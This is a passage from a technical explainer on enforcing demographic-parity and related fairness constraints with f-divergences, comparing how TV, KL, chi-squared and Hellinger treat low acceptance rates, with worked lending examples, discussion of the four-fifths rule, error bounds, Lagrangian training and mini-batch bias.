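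When the groups' true rates differ, the better models among those that satisfy equalized odds have larger parity gaps. People who trust the labels will see this as a reason to condition on them. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls statistical parity "generally weak and imperfect" and gives a case in which requiring it means choosing the wrong model over the perfect one. If the true rates are equal, the conflict disappears, because equalized odds then implies statistical parity.

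Comparing men and women with the same label can miss a disparity when the labels are wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women are good workers, but managers recorded all 500 of those men as good and only 250 of those women. A model that reproduces these records perfectly would hire 500 men and 250 women. Men and women with the same recorded label get identical decisions, so the divergence is zero for both labels. Yet the model hires all the good male workers but only half of the good female workers. Comparing all men with all women gives a TV of 0.25, because that comparison doesn't use the recorded labels.

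Comparing predictions only among cases with the same label can miss unfairness when the label is itself someone's judgement. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* uses KL divergence to compare groups' predictions, both overall and among cases in which a surgeon made the same decision. If surgeons treat two groups differently, a model can copy the difference and still have zero divergence among cases with the same decision. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* suggests that ignoring labels may be useful when the groups are so different that no comparison between their members is legitimate, or when the raters lack the expertise to compare candidates across groups.

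Conditioning on the label leaves fewer people in each comparison. In the census records that Kamishima and colleagues describe, 11% of the women have a high income, so an equal-opportunity penalty would use the predictions for only about one woman in nine. Conditioning is easiest to justify when the label records an event, such as a missed repayment, and every group has plenty of people with each label. Even then, a bank observes repayment only for the loans it granted, so rejected applicants have no label.

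### Predictions or internal representations

A neural network turns a person's features into a list of internal numbers, called a representation, and computes its prediction from them. A constraint on the representation covers every decision later based on it alone, and also suits models whose output isn't a single score. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, where the same finding can be validly worded in many ways. They trained a small classifier to guess patients' age, sex and race from the representation, and used it to estimate and reduce the mutual information between the representation and these attributes. Their aim was equal report quality for every group, not demographic parity. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025)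 target demographic parity. Their method keeps the parity gap of every later model below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, or reports that it found no solution. It trains an adversary to produce the largest gap it can and then tests the result on separate data, so the guarantee depends on how close that adversary comes to the best possible one. Removing group information can also remove useful information. An inequality in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) implies that a representation with no information about the group can contain no more information about the outcome than the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the group is known. For two equally large groups with repayment rates of 50% and 30%, this maximum is 97% of the total uncertainty about repayment, so it is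 hardly a restriction, but it becomes severe when group and outcome are closely linked. If a model has only one use, a constraint on its predictions is enough and leaves training more freedom.

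## How does the choice of divergence change what is enforced?

The function f determines how much weight each difference between the two compared distributions gets. For yes/no decisions and two groups, the choice of f matters little when both acceptance rates are near one half, but a great deal when one is close to 0 or 1.

The table shows this for two pairs of rates, each with a parity gap of 0.10. P is always the group with the higher rate. In the last column, the limit on each divergence is its value for 0.50 against 0.40, so every limit allows a gap of at most 0.10 when the lower rate is 0.40. The column gives the largest gap the same limit allows when the lower rate is 0.01.

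| Divergence | 0.50 against 0.40 | 0.11 against 0.01 | Gap allowed above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.030 |
| KL | 0.020 | 0.169 | 0.026 |
| Chi-squared | 0.042 | 1.01 | 0.020 |

All four limits allow a lender to accept 50% of one group and 40% of the other. If the lender accepts 1% of one group, the total variation limit lets it accept up to 11% of the other, while the chi-squared limit lets it accept up to about 3%.

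The difference comes from the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.25 in the first pair and 11 in the second. At a ratio of 11, f is 5 for TV, 5.4 for squared Hellinger, 26.4 for KL and 100 for chi-squared. The formula multiplies each of these by the lower rate, 0.01, so "accept" alone contributes 1.00 to chi-squared but only 0.05 to TV. With two outcomes, chi-squared simplifies to (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the rate under P and q the rate under Q. The denominator is 0.24 when q is 0.40 and 0.0099 when q is 0.01, so the same gap gives a chi-squared value about 24 times larger in the second pair.

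Rare outcomes matter in the same way when the predictions are scores. Suppose the top score band contains 2% of the men and 1% of the women, and a middle band contains 21% of the men and 20% of the women. Both bands contribute 0.005 to TV, but the top band contributes 0.01 to chi-squared and the middle band only 0.0005. A chi-squared penalty therefore pushes training to equalise the sparsely populated ends of the score range, which is desirable if the top band gets the best interest rates and wasteful if nobody's treatment depends on being in those bands.

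### Absolute gaps, ratios and the four-fifths rule

A limit on total variation allows the same gap in percentage points whatever the groups' rates are. A ratio rule instead requires the lower rate to be at least a set fraction of the higher one. The best-known example is the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact in hiring.

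Rates of 0.50 and 0.40 just pass the four-fifths rule. If the lower rate is 0.01, the rule allows a higher rate of at most 0.0125, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point. The smooth divergences in the table fall between difference rules and ratio rules, because they tighten as rates fall, but more slowly than a ratio rule does. At low rates, a chi-squared limit allows a gap that shrinks roughly with the square root of the lower rate. A chi-squared limit that just allows rates of 0.50 and 0.40, a ratio of 1.25, allows a ratio of about 3 when the lower rate is 0.01 and more than 7 when it is 0.001.

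At high acceptance rates the order reverses. Acceptance rates of 0.99 and 0.89 pass the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.90. But the rejection rates are 0.01 and 0.11, and an f-divergence treats acceptance and rejection the same way, so with the 0.99 group as Q, all four divergences have the same values as in the table's second pair. The chi-squared limit of 0.042 would rule out these rates.

The hockey-stick divergence with f(t) = max(t − 1.25, 0) reproduces the four-fifths rule exactly if P is the group with the higher acceptance rate. This divergence is zero when no outcome is more than 1.25 times as likely under P as under Q. Since P's rejection rate is lower than Q's, only acceptances can violate this condition, so the divergence is zero exactly when the acceptance rates satisfy p ≤ 1.25q. If P is instead the group with the lower acceptance rate, the same divergence constrains rejection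 rates, and acceptance rates of 0.99 and 0.89 fail even though they satisfy the four-fifths rule.

The rule now has weak legal standing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions through liability for "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. OPM, the government's personnel agency, then removed the Guidelines from the federal hiring rules, effective July 31. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent its own proposal to rescind them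 to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act itself cover screening by AI. The EEOC has said that it will shift its enforcement away from disparate-impact claims, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*, an article about the withdrawal of separate guidelines on affirmative action. An employer can therefore no longer assume that a ratio of 0.8 will satisfy a regulator, or that a court will ignore a lower one. As a design choice, the ratio still shows when an applicant from one group is several times as likely to succeed as an applicant from another, which TV misses at low rates.

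### Near parity, the smooth divergences agree

Close to parity, every smooth f-divergence behaves like a multiple of chi-squared, and the second derivative of f at 1 sets the multiple. Near t = 1, a smooth f is approximately

f(t) ≈ f′(1)(t − 1) + ½f″(1)(t − 1)²,

because f(1) = 0. The ratios P/Q average 1 under Q, so the first term disappears from the divergence. The second term averages to chi-squared times f″(1)/2, which gives

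D_f(P||Q) ≈ (f″(1)/2) · χ²(P||Q).

For KL and reverse KL, f″(1) is 1, so both are about half of chi-squared. For squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon it is ½, so both are about a quarter of chi-squared. When the two groups' rates are 0.50 and 0.40, chi-squared is 0.0417. The approximation then gives 0.0208 for KL (the true value is 0.0204) and 0.0104 for squared Hellinger (the true value is 0.0101).

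Close to parity, the smooth penalties therefore differ only in scale. A weight of 1 on chi-squared has about the same effect as a weight of 2 on KL or 4 on squared Hellinger, so comparing two divergences at the same weight λ compares a strong penalty with a weak one. Baharlouei and colleagues avoid this by searching a different range of weights for each divergence, and their curves of accuracy against unfairness are close together where the parity gap is small.

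Half of chi-squared approximates KL well when the ratios of the two groups' probabilities are close to 1, which a small difference in rates does not guarantee. Rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is 2. Half of chi-squared is 0.0051 in this case, while KL is 0.0039. For rates of 0.11 and 0.01, half of chi-squared is 0.505, about three times the KL of 0.169.

*Bounds on f-Divergences between Distributions within Generalized Quasi-ε-Neighborhood* (2024) includes a bound based on the ratios P/Q. If no ratio differs from 1 by more than r, chi-squared is at most 2r times TV. For rates of 0.50 and 0.40, r is 0.25 and the bound is 0.05, close to the true value of 0.042. The approximation does not apply to TV because its f has a kink at 1.

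### Complete separation and empty cells

Far from parity, some divergences have a maximum and others can grow without limit. Sason and Verdú show that this depends on f(0) and the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. An outcome that never occurs under P contributes f(0) times its probability under Q, and an outcome that never occurs under Q contributes that limit times its probability under P. If the two groups have no outcome in common, the divergence is the sum of f(0) and the limit.

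The sum of f(0) and the limit of f(u)/u as u grows is ½ + ½ = 1 for TV, 2 for squared Hellinger, and 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for Jensen-Shannon. For KL, f(u)/u is ln u, which grows without bound, so KL(P||Q) is infinite whenever P gives some outcome a positive probability and Q gives it none. The same is true of chi-squared. Reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case, when Q gives some outcome a positive probability and P gives it none.

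These infinities can arise from trivial differences. Suppose a lender accepts 1 of 1,000 men and none of 30 women. The parity gap is 0.001, and squared Hellinger is also about 0.001, but KL(men||women) and chi-squared(men||women) are infinite. Replacing the women's zero with a small number removes the infinity, but the result depends on the number chosen. With one in a million, chi-squared is about 1, and with one in a billion it is about 1,000. A model that outputs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 never produces an exact zero, but its outputs can be close enough to zero to cause the same instability.

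An unbounded divergence also has an advantage when used as a penalty. A bounded divergence can add at most λ times its maximum to the training loss. Under squared Hellinger, whose maximum is 2, complete separation of the groups adds 0.02 at λ = 0.01, so training will favor separation if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. The KL penalty grows without limit as one group's acceptance rate approaches zero and the other's does not, so complete exclusion cannot minimize the penalized loss at any positive λ.

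This advantage mostly disappears when each group is compared with the whole population, because KL and chi-squared are then finite even if the groups have no outcome in common. In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) write chi-squared between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals as a sum of K − 1 numbers between 0 and 1, where K is the number of groups. So with two groups it cannot exceed 1, even if the lender accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

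### Which group comes first

KL and chi-squared are not symmetric, so the developer has to decide which group is P and which is Q. The order matters little when the two distributions are similar. If the groups' positive prediction rates are 0.50 and 0.40, chi-squared is 0.042 with the higher-rate group as P and 0.040 with the lower-rate group as P, and KL is 0.0204 and 0.0201 in the same order. The order matters much more for rates of 0.11 and 0.01, where chi-squared is 1.01 and 0.10, and KL is 0.169 and 0.081, again with the higher-rate group as P first.

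Reversing the order of the groups also changes the allowed gaps. If the lower-rate group comes first and the limit again allows a gap of 0.10 above 0.40, the gap allowed above 0.01 rises from 0.020 to 0.046 for chi-squared and from 0.026 to 0.034 for KL. A developer who wants strict treatment of very low acceptance rates should put the low-rate group second, where its rate is in the denominator. However, either group can become the one with the lower rate during training, so a fixed order is strict about one group's exclusion and lenient about the other's. Adding the divergences from both orders avoids this problem. For KL, the sum is an f-divergence that Sason and Verdú list as Jeffreys' divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1) ln t.

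The order also affects which group's decisions change. A developer can narrow the gap between 0.11 and 0.01 by raising the lower rate to 0.02 or lowering the higher rate to 0.10.

| | 0.11 against 0.01 | Lower rate raised to 0.02 | Higher rate cut to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| KL | 0.169 | 0.102 | 0.144 |
| Chi-squared | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

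TV falls by the same amount whether the lender accepts more people from the disadvantaged group or fewer from the advantaged group. All three smooth divergences fall more with the first change, and for chi-squared the fall is about three times as large. This matters because cutting the higher rate improves the measure without helping anyone. At high acceptance rates the pattern reverses because rejection becomes the rarer outcome. With rates of 0.99 and 0.89, cutting the higher rate to 0.98 reduces chi-squared to 0.41, while raising the lower rate to 0.90 reduces it only to 0.82.

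Comparing each group with the whole population also requires choosing which comes first in the divergence, the joint distribution or the product of the marginals. Fukuchi and Sakuma reverse the usual order but also alter f, and the two changes cancel out. Their chi-squared is therefore the ordinary divergence of the joint distribution from the product, and their KL is ordinary mutual information. A developer who combined their order with the f from Baharlouei and colleagues would get a different measure, which is infinite whenever some group never receives an outcome that others do.

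### From a divergence to a guaranteed gap

A KL of 0.02 means little to a regulator, but inequalities turn it into a largest possible TV and so into a largest possible parity gap. The best known is Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 · TV². Sason and Verdú credit the proof to Csiszár and Kullback, and soon afterwards Kemperman, although it bears Pinsker's name. For yes/no decisions, these bounds hold whatever the two rates are:

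| Divergence | The parity gap is at most | Bound for 0.50 against 0.40 | Bound for 0.11 against 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | √(KL/2) | 0.101 | 0.291 |
| Squared Hellinger, H | √(H(1 − H/4)) | 0.101 | 0.236 |
| Chi-squared | ½√(chi-squared) | 0.102 | 0.503 |

The true gap is 0.10 in both pairs, but the bounds are almost exact for rates near one half and loose for rates near zero. For chi-squared, the gap is exactly √(χ² · q(1 − q)). The bound replaces q(1 − q) with its maximum of ¼, reached at q = ½, which gives the factor of ½. A developer who knows that q is 0.01 can use the exact formula and recover the gap of 0.10.

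Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing when KL is above 2, because it then limits the gap only to a number above 1. Sason and Verdú list another bound, TV² ≤ 1 − e^(−KL), which is always below 1. At a KL of 2, it limits the gap to 0.93, which is of little use as a fairness guarantee but does show that the two groups' prediction distributions overlap.

A divergence limit that keeps the gap between groups' rates within a target at every rate is stricter than necessary when rates are low. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, a developer can limit KL to 0.005 or chi-squared to 0.01. But when one group's rate is 0.01, the KL limit restricts the gap to about 0.011 and the chi-squared limit to about 0.010. The model then loses accuracy by bringing rates closer together when they already met the target, which is unnecessary unless the developer chose a smooth divergence to treat low rates more strictly.

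Limiting some divergences also limits others. Squared Hellinger is never greater than KL, and KL is never greater than ln(1 + χ²), so a limit on chi-squared limits all the others in the first table. The reverse does not hold. Sason and Verdú observe that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV while their KL is arbitrarily large, as with the lender who accepted 1 of 1,000 men and none of 30 women.

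KL and chi-squared have an upper limit in terms of TV if no outcome is too rare. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) gives chi-squared ≤ 4 · TV²/q_min, where q_min is the probability of the rarest outcome. At a TV of 0.10, this bound is 0.10 if q_min is 0.40, but 4 if q_min is 0.01. Merging sparse score bands before computing a divergence raises q_min and makes the smooth divergences behave more like TV.

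### Does chi-squared bound the gap?

The bounds so far apply to two groups compared with each other. f-FERM compares every group with the whole population, and Baharlouei and colleagues state, without giving conditions, that the chi-squared version of this measure is an upper bound on the parity gap, which they call the parity violation.

With two groups, an exact formula tests the statement. Let the groups' shares of the population be π₁ and π₂, the gap between their rates g, and the overall acceptance rate m. Group 1's rate differs from m by π₂g and group 2's by π₁g, in opposite directions. Each group's chi-squared divergence from the population is its squared difference divided by m(1 − m). Weighting the two by the groups' shares gives

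χ² = (π₁π₂² + π₂π₁²) · g²/(m(1 − m)) = π₁π₂ · g²/(m(1 − m)),

because π₁ + π₂ = 1. Solving for the gap gives

g² = χ² · m(1 − m)/(π₁π₂).

For two groups of equal size with acceptance rates of 0.50 and 0.40, m is 0.45 and chi-squared is 0.0101. The gap between the acceptance rates is 0.10, about ten times chi-squared, so the proposition is false as stated, even in an ordinary case.

Baharlouei and colleagues base their proof on a lemma by Lowy and colleagues, but the bound in that lemma is √χ², not χ². The lemma also bounds a different quantity, the largest difference between the joint probability of a group and a decision and the product of their separate probabilities. With two groups, that difference is π₁π₂g, which is at most a quarter of the gap. For the lender it is 0.025, which is below √χ² = 0.1005, as the lemma requires. Lowy and colleagues call this quantity "demographic parity violation"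 too, which probably explains the mix-up. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), a later paper on the same kind of penalty, also cites the lemma without its square root.

With the square root restored, the statement about the gap is true when the two groups are equally large. Then π₁π₂ is ¼ and m(1 − m) is at most ¼, so g ≤ √χ². *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) contains a more general result that implies the same bound for any number of outcomes, with TV in place of the gap. For unequal groups the bound can fail. If the lender accepts 10% of a group that makes up 1% of the population and 50% of everyone else, √χ² is 0.08 and the gap is 0.40.

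For two groups, g ≤ ½√(χ²/(π₁π₂)) always holds, since m(1 − m) never exceeds ¼. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, a developer needs a chi-squared of at most 0.0025 for equal groups, 0.0009 if one group makes up 10% of the population and 0.0001 if it makes up 1%. With more than two groups, the same reasoning gives a bound for any pair i and j, with 1/(π₁π₂) replaced by (π_i + π_j)/(π_iπ_j). For four equal groups, the gap can therefore exceed √χ², reaching as much as 1.41√χ².

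Lowy and colleagues make a similar error in another lemma, where they claim that their chi-squared measure is never smaller than the Rényi correlation, the largest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the group. For yes/no decisions and two groups, the Rényi correlation is the size of the ordinary correlation, and chi-squared is its square. For the lender, the correlation is 0.1005 and chi-squared is 0.0101. Baharlouei and colleagues repeat the claim.

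This doesn't undermine the methods as training procedures, because a chi-squared of zero still means parity, and a smaller value still means a smaller gap if the groups' shares and the overall acceptance rate stay the same. The authors also measured the actual gaps in their experiments. But Lowy and colleagues conclude that a small chi-squared guarantees that a model does well on the other measures, and their remark that loose bounds are not a practical concern is too optimistic when one group is small. Developers should not report the penalty's value as a guarantee of the gap's size.

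### The most accurate classifier uses a threshold for each group

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's group and true probability of repaying, and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If the lender accepts a man with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects a man with a 60% chance, the expected number of errors is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Swapping the two decisions cuts this to 0.8 and leaves the men's acceptance rate unchanged. The best way to accept any given share of a group is therefore to accept the members most likely to repay, which means setting a probability threshold for that group.

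Every f-divergence between two groups' yes/no decisions depends only on the two acceptance rates. A developer can therefore replace any classifier that satisfies a limit on the divergence with one that uses a threshold for each group, keeping the same acceptance rates and making no more errors. Ties at a threshold may have to be broken at random. The choice of f only determines which pairs of acceptance rates the limit allows.

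Following earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, give the best thresholds under a limit on the parity gap. Without a limit, the best threshold is ½ for everyone. The limit raises it to ½ + τ/(2π) for the group with the higher acceptance rate and lowers it to ½ − τ/(2π′) for the other group, where π and π′ are the groups' respective shares of the population and τ is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit.

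For example, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. The men's chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the women's between 0 and 0.8.

| | Men's threshold | Women's threshold | Men accepted | Women accepted | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 37.5% | none |
| Gap of at most 0.05 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 46.7% | 41.7% | 0.13 per 100 people |
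| Exact parity | 0.556 | 0.444 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.35 per 100 people |

The loss in accuracy is small because the only decisions that change are for people whose chances of repaying are close to one half. The loss grows faster than the gap closes, so removing the last 0.05 of the gap reduces accuracy more than removing the first 0.075.

A TV penalty can produce exact parity, while a smooth penalty only approaches it. Opening a small gap g from parity reduces the error rate by about 0.056 · g, where 0.056 is the value of τ at parity. A TV penalty adds λ · g, so if λ is above 0.056, any gap raises the total of error rate and penalty. A chi-squared penalty adds roughly 4λ · g², which is smaller than 0.056 · g when g is small enough, so some gap always lowers the total, however large λ is. With chi-squared(men||women), λ = 0.056 leaves a gap of about 0.06, λ = 1 leaves 0.006 and λ = 10 leaves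 0.0007. A smooth divergence gives exact parity only when used as a constraint with a limit of zero.

The weight a TV penalty needs to close the gap between two groups' acceptance rates is never greater than π, the smaller group's share of the population. This follows from Xue and Yu's result that τ cannot exceed π. It can also be shown directly. A developer can close a gap of g by changing only the smaller group's acceptance rate, which changes decisions for a fraction π · g of the population. Each changed decision causes at most one extra error, so closing the gap adds at most π · g to the error rate. A weight above 0.5 is therefore always enough for two equal groups, and a weight above 0.01 is enough when the smaller group is 1% of the population. In the f-FERM version, TV is 2π(1 − π) times the gap, so the required weight is larger but never more than 1. These guarantees assume that training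 minimises the error rate and finds the best classifier, but in practice it minimises a smoother loss.

If a developer evaluates models by error rate and parity gap, no other divergence can do better than TV under these ideal conditions. A limit on TV is a limit on the gap, so the best classifier under it has the fewest errors of any classifier with a gap that small. When experiments find that another divergence gives a better trade-off, the cause must be something else, such as the training algorithm, the use of average scores instead of decisions, or noisy estimates from small batches. Chi-squared or KL can still be the right choice for a developer who considers positive prediction rates of 11% and 1% worse than rates of 50% and 40%, since the parity gap, which is 10 points in both cases, is then the wrong measure.

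Separate thresholds are not always available. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to use different cut-off scores for applicants of different race or sex on employment tests. A model that never receives the group as an input can't apply them either. Its most accurate rule under a TV limit adjusts each applicant's threshold based on the probability, given their other features, that they belong to each group, so a man whose record resembles the typical woman's gets a lower threshold. The divergence still depends only on the two acceptance rates, so f determines only which pairs of rates are allowed, but achieving any given pair reduces accuracy at least as much as it would with a threshold for each group.

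## How is the constraint imposed during training?

Keeping an f-divergence between groups below a limit is difficult during training for two reasons. A training algorithm minimises a single number, so the developer has to build the limit into that number. The f-divergence also compares the prediction distributions of whole groups, while each training step uses a mini-batch that may contain only a few members of each group.

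### Turning a limit into a weight

Write L for the loss, D for the divergence and η for its limit. The Lagrangian combines them:

L + λ(D − η), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The developer looks for the model that minimises the largest value of this expression over all λ ≥ 0. If a model exceeds the limit, D − η is positive and the expression grows without bound as λ grows, so that model cannot be the solution. If a model meets the limit, the largest value is L, at λ = 0. The solution is therefore the model with the lowest loss among those that meet the limit.

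In practice, training alternates between the model and λ. It takes a step that reduces L + λD, exactly as with a penalty, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + s(D − η)),

where s is a step size. The multiplier rises while the divergence exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. If η is 0.01, s is 10 and the lender's KL is 0.0204, the first update raises λ from 0 to 0.104. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a penalty with a fixed weight as the special case s = 0, in which λ never leaves its starting value.

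### What a sweep over λ finds

Baharlouei, Zhong and Monnier and their colleagues all train with several fixed weights and plot accuracy against unfairness. To see why this traces a curve, suppose training finds the exact minimum of L + λD, and compare the models for two weights, λ₁ < λ₂. Each model has the lowest total at its own weight, so

L₁ + λ₁D₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁D₂ and L₂ + λ₂D₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂D₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₂ − D₁) ≤ 0, so D₂ ≤ D₁. The left-hand inequality then gives L₂ ≥ L₁. Raising λ therefore never increases the divergence or reduces the loss. Each model also has the lowest loss possible at its level of divergence, because a model with no more divergence and a smaller loss would have a lower total.

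However, a sweep can skip parts of the curve. Suppose a lender has only three models to choose from.

| Model | Loss | Divergence | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.518 |
| B | 0.508 | 0.010 | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.517 |
| C | 0.512 | 0.000 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.512 |

A limit of η = 0.010 selects model B, but no weight λ does, because B has a lower total than A only if λ is above 0.8 and a lower total than C only if λ is below 0.4. Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure in a one-variable problem, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε for x between 0 and π/2. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary.

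A lender who is willing to randomise can do better than B by tossing a fair coin between A and C, which gives a loss of 0.506 and a divergence of at most 0.010. The same is true of every point that an ideal sweep skips, and Zhong and Tandon rely on this when they join their results into a convex curve. A lender who cannot justify deciding loans by a coin toss still needs B, and so needs a limit.

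Tuning the weight is the more common problem, because knowing a good weight for one setting helps little in choosing one for another. Baharlouei and colleagues searched weights from 0 to 50 for reverse KL, 0 to 150 for KL and 0 to 300 for chi-squared, and above these ranges the models predicted 0 for everyone. Zhong and Tandon searched from 0 to 9 on tables of personal data and from 0 to 500 on photographs of faces. Testing each value takes a full training run, and Zhong and Tandon trained five times with each value, using different random seeds.

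Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty weight by bisection for a different constraint, that at least half of a network's parameters be zero. A method with an adaptive multiplier can solve the same problem in one run. In another test, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. No fixed weight they tried came within a percentage point of the target, but the adaptive multiplier did with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

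They also object that a fixed penalty weight λ hides policy decisions. Lowering λ from 5 to 3 looks like routine tuning, even if it has the same effect as visibly raising a limit on the parity gap from 0.05 to 0.08. They apply this argument only to non-negotiable requirements, and accept penalties when fairness is one preference among several.

An adaptive multiplier can oscillate, and in the cosine problem it found the right answer only with an update rule that damps the oscillations. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed algorithms for constrained training and found none with a convergence guarantee for the general case, in which the loss and the constraint are both estimated from random samples and the network is neither convex nor smooth. Only three handle sampled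 inequality constraints, such as D ≤ η, and those three need assumptions that ordinary neural networks violate.

### Why small batches mislead

The loss is an average over people, so its value on a random mini-batch is correct on average, but this isn't true of a divergence. Suppose a mini-batch contains eight men and eight women, and the true acceptance rate is 0.5 for both. The acceptance rate among eight people has a variance of 0.25/8 = 0.03125, so the difference between the two sampled rates has a variance of 0.0625. The squared gap therefore averages 0.0625, as if the true gap were 0.25, even though the true gap is zero. With 128 people per group, the average is still 0.0039, as if the gap were 0.06.

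For every f-divergence, the average divergence over many batches is at least the true divergence, because f-divergences are jointly convex and the batch distributions average to the true ones. For KL, the error can be infinite. In one batch out of 128, all eight women get the same decision, and KL(men||women) is then infinite unless all eight men get that decision too.

More training steps average out noise in the gradients but not bias. According to Baharlouei and colleagues, biased gradients can prevent gradient descent from converging even on strongly convex problems, which have a single minimum and are normally easy to solve.

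Using scores instead of decisions reduces the bias without removing it. If the scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between the average scores of eight men and eight women averages 0.021, the square of a 0.14 gap, although the true gap is zero. This excess is the variance of the scores divided by the number of people, summed over the two groups. Training can reduce it by pulling all the scores in a group towards their average, so even a model with exact parity is penalized for giving good and bad applicants different scores.

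The bias does more harm when the multiplier λ is adaptive. Suppose the limit on the squared gap is 0.01, which allows a gap of 0.10. With eight people per group, a model with exact parity has an average measured squared gap of 0.0625, so λ keeps rising even though the model meets the limit.

Applying the limit separately to each batch doesn't work either. With eight people per group, the smallest nonzero gap is 0.125, so a limit of 0.05 requires exactly equal numbers of acceptances. A model with a true rate of 0.5 in both groups meets this requirement in only 20% of batches. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) warns that limits on each small batch may restrict a model too much. When the finished model makes predictions in small batches, the paper's method carries a penalty from one batch to the next and enforces the limit over all the batches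 together.

Other remedies solve only part of the problem. One is to include the same number of people from each group in every batch. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) states that this makes the gradients of its own penalty unbiased, but it does not remove the bias for a squared gap, which is present in the example even though every batch has eight people from each group. Another remedy, often used when memory is limited, is to add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. *FairNVT* (2026) does this and notes that it makes the updates less noisy, but the training code still computes the penalty within each small batch, so the bias remains.

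How much this matters depends on the batch size and the number of groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tried batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found that batch size had small effects on fairness, in different directions. At the benchmark's default batch size of 256, the bias for two equal groups with evenly spread scores would be equivalent to a gap of 0.04. The problem is serious for batches of a few people, which Lowy and colleagues tested, and for data with many small groups.

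### Rewriting the divergence as a maximum

The bias arises because f is curved. If the penalty were linear in the two distributions, its value on a mini-batch would be correct on average, as the loss is. The variational form makes the penalty linear in the distributions by adding auxiliary variables.

A convex function is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie below it. For a slope a, the highest such line is a·t − f*(a), where

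f*(a) = max over t of (a·t − f(t))

is the convex conjugate of f. Taking the highest of these lines at each t gives back the function:

f(t) = max over a of (a·t − f*(a)).

For chi-squared, f(t) = (t − 1)². To find the conjugate, differentiate a·t − (t − 1)² with respect to t and set the result to zero. This gives a = 2(t − 1), so t = 1 + a/2. Substituting this value gives

f*(a) = a(1 + a/2) − (a/2)² = a + a²/4.

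We can check the result by maximising a·t − a − a²/4 over a. The derivative is t − 1 − a/2, so the maximum is at a = 2(t − 1), where the value is 2(t − 1)² − (t − 1)² = (t − 1)², as expected.

Now replace t with the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each prediction x, and give each x its own variable a(x). Multiplying by Q(x) cancels the denominator, so

D_f(P||Q) = max over a of Σ [a(x)P(x) − f*(a(x))Q(x)].

For any fixed choice of the variables, this sum is linear in P and Q. In the lender's case, with approval rates of 0.50 and 0.40, the ratios are 1.25 for "approve" and 0.833 for "reject", so the values that maximize the sum for chi-squared are 0.5 and −0.333. The conjugates at these values are 0.5625 and −0.3056, and the sum is (0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5625 × 0.40) + (−0.333 × 0.50 + 0.3056 × 0.60) = 0.025 + 0.0167 = 0.0417, which is the chi-squared value. Any other values give a smaller sum, such as 0.0375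 for 0.3 and −0.3.

The other divergences work the same way. Wherever f is differentiable, the best a is the slope of f at the ratio t.

| Divergence | f*(a) | Values of a allowed | Best a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | a + a²/4 | any | 2(t − 1) |
| KL | e^(a − 1) | any | 1 + ln t |
| Reverse KL | −1 − ln(−a) | below 0 | −1/t |
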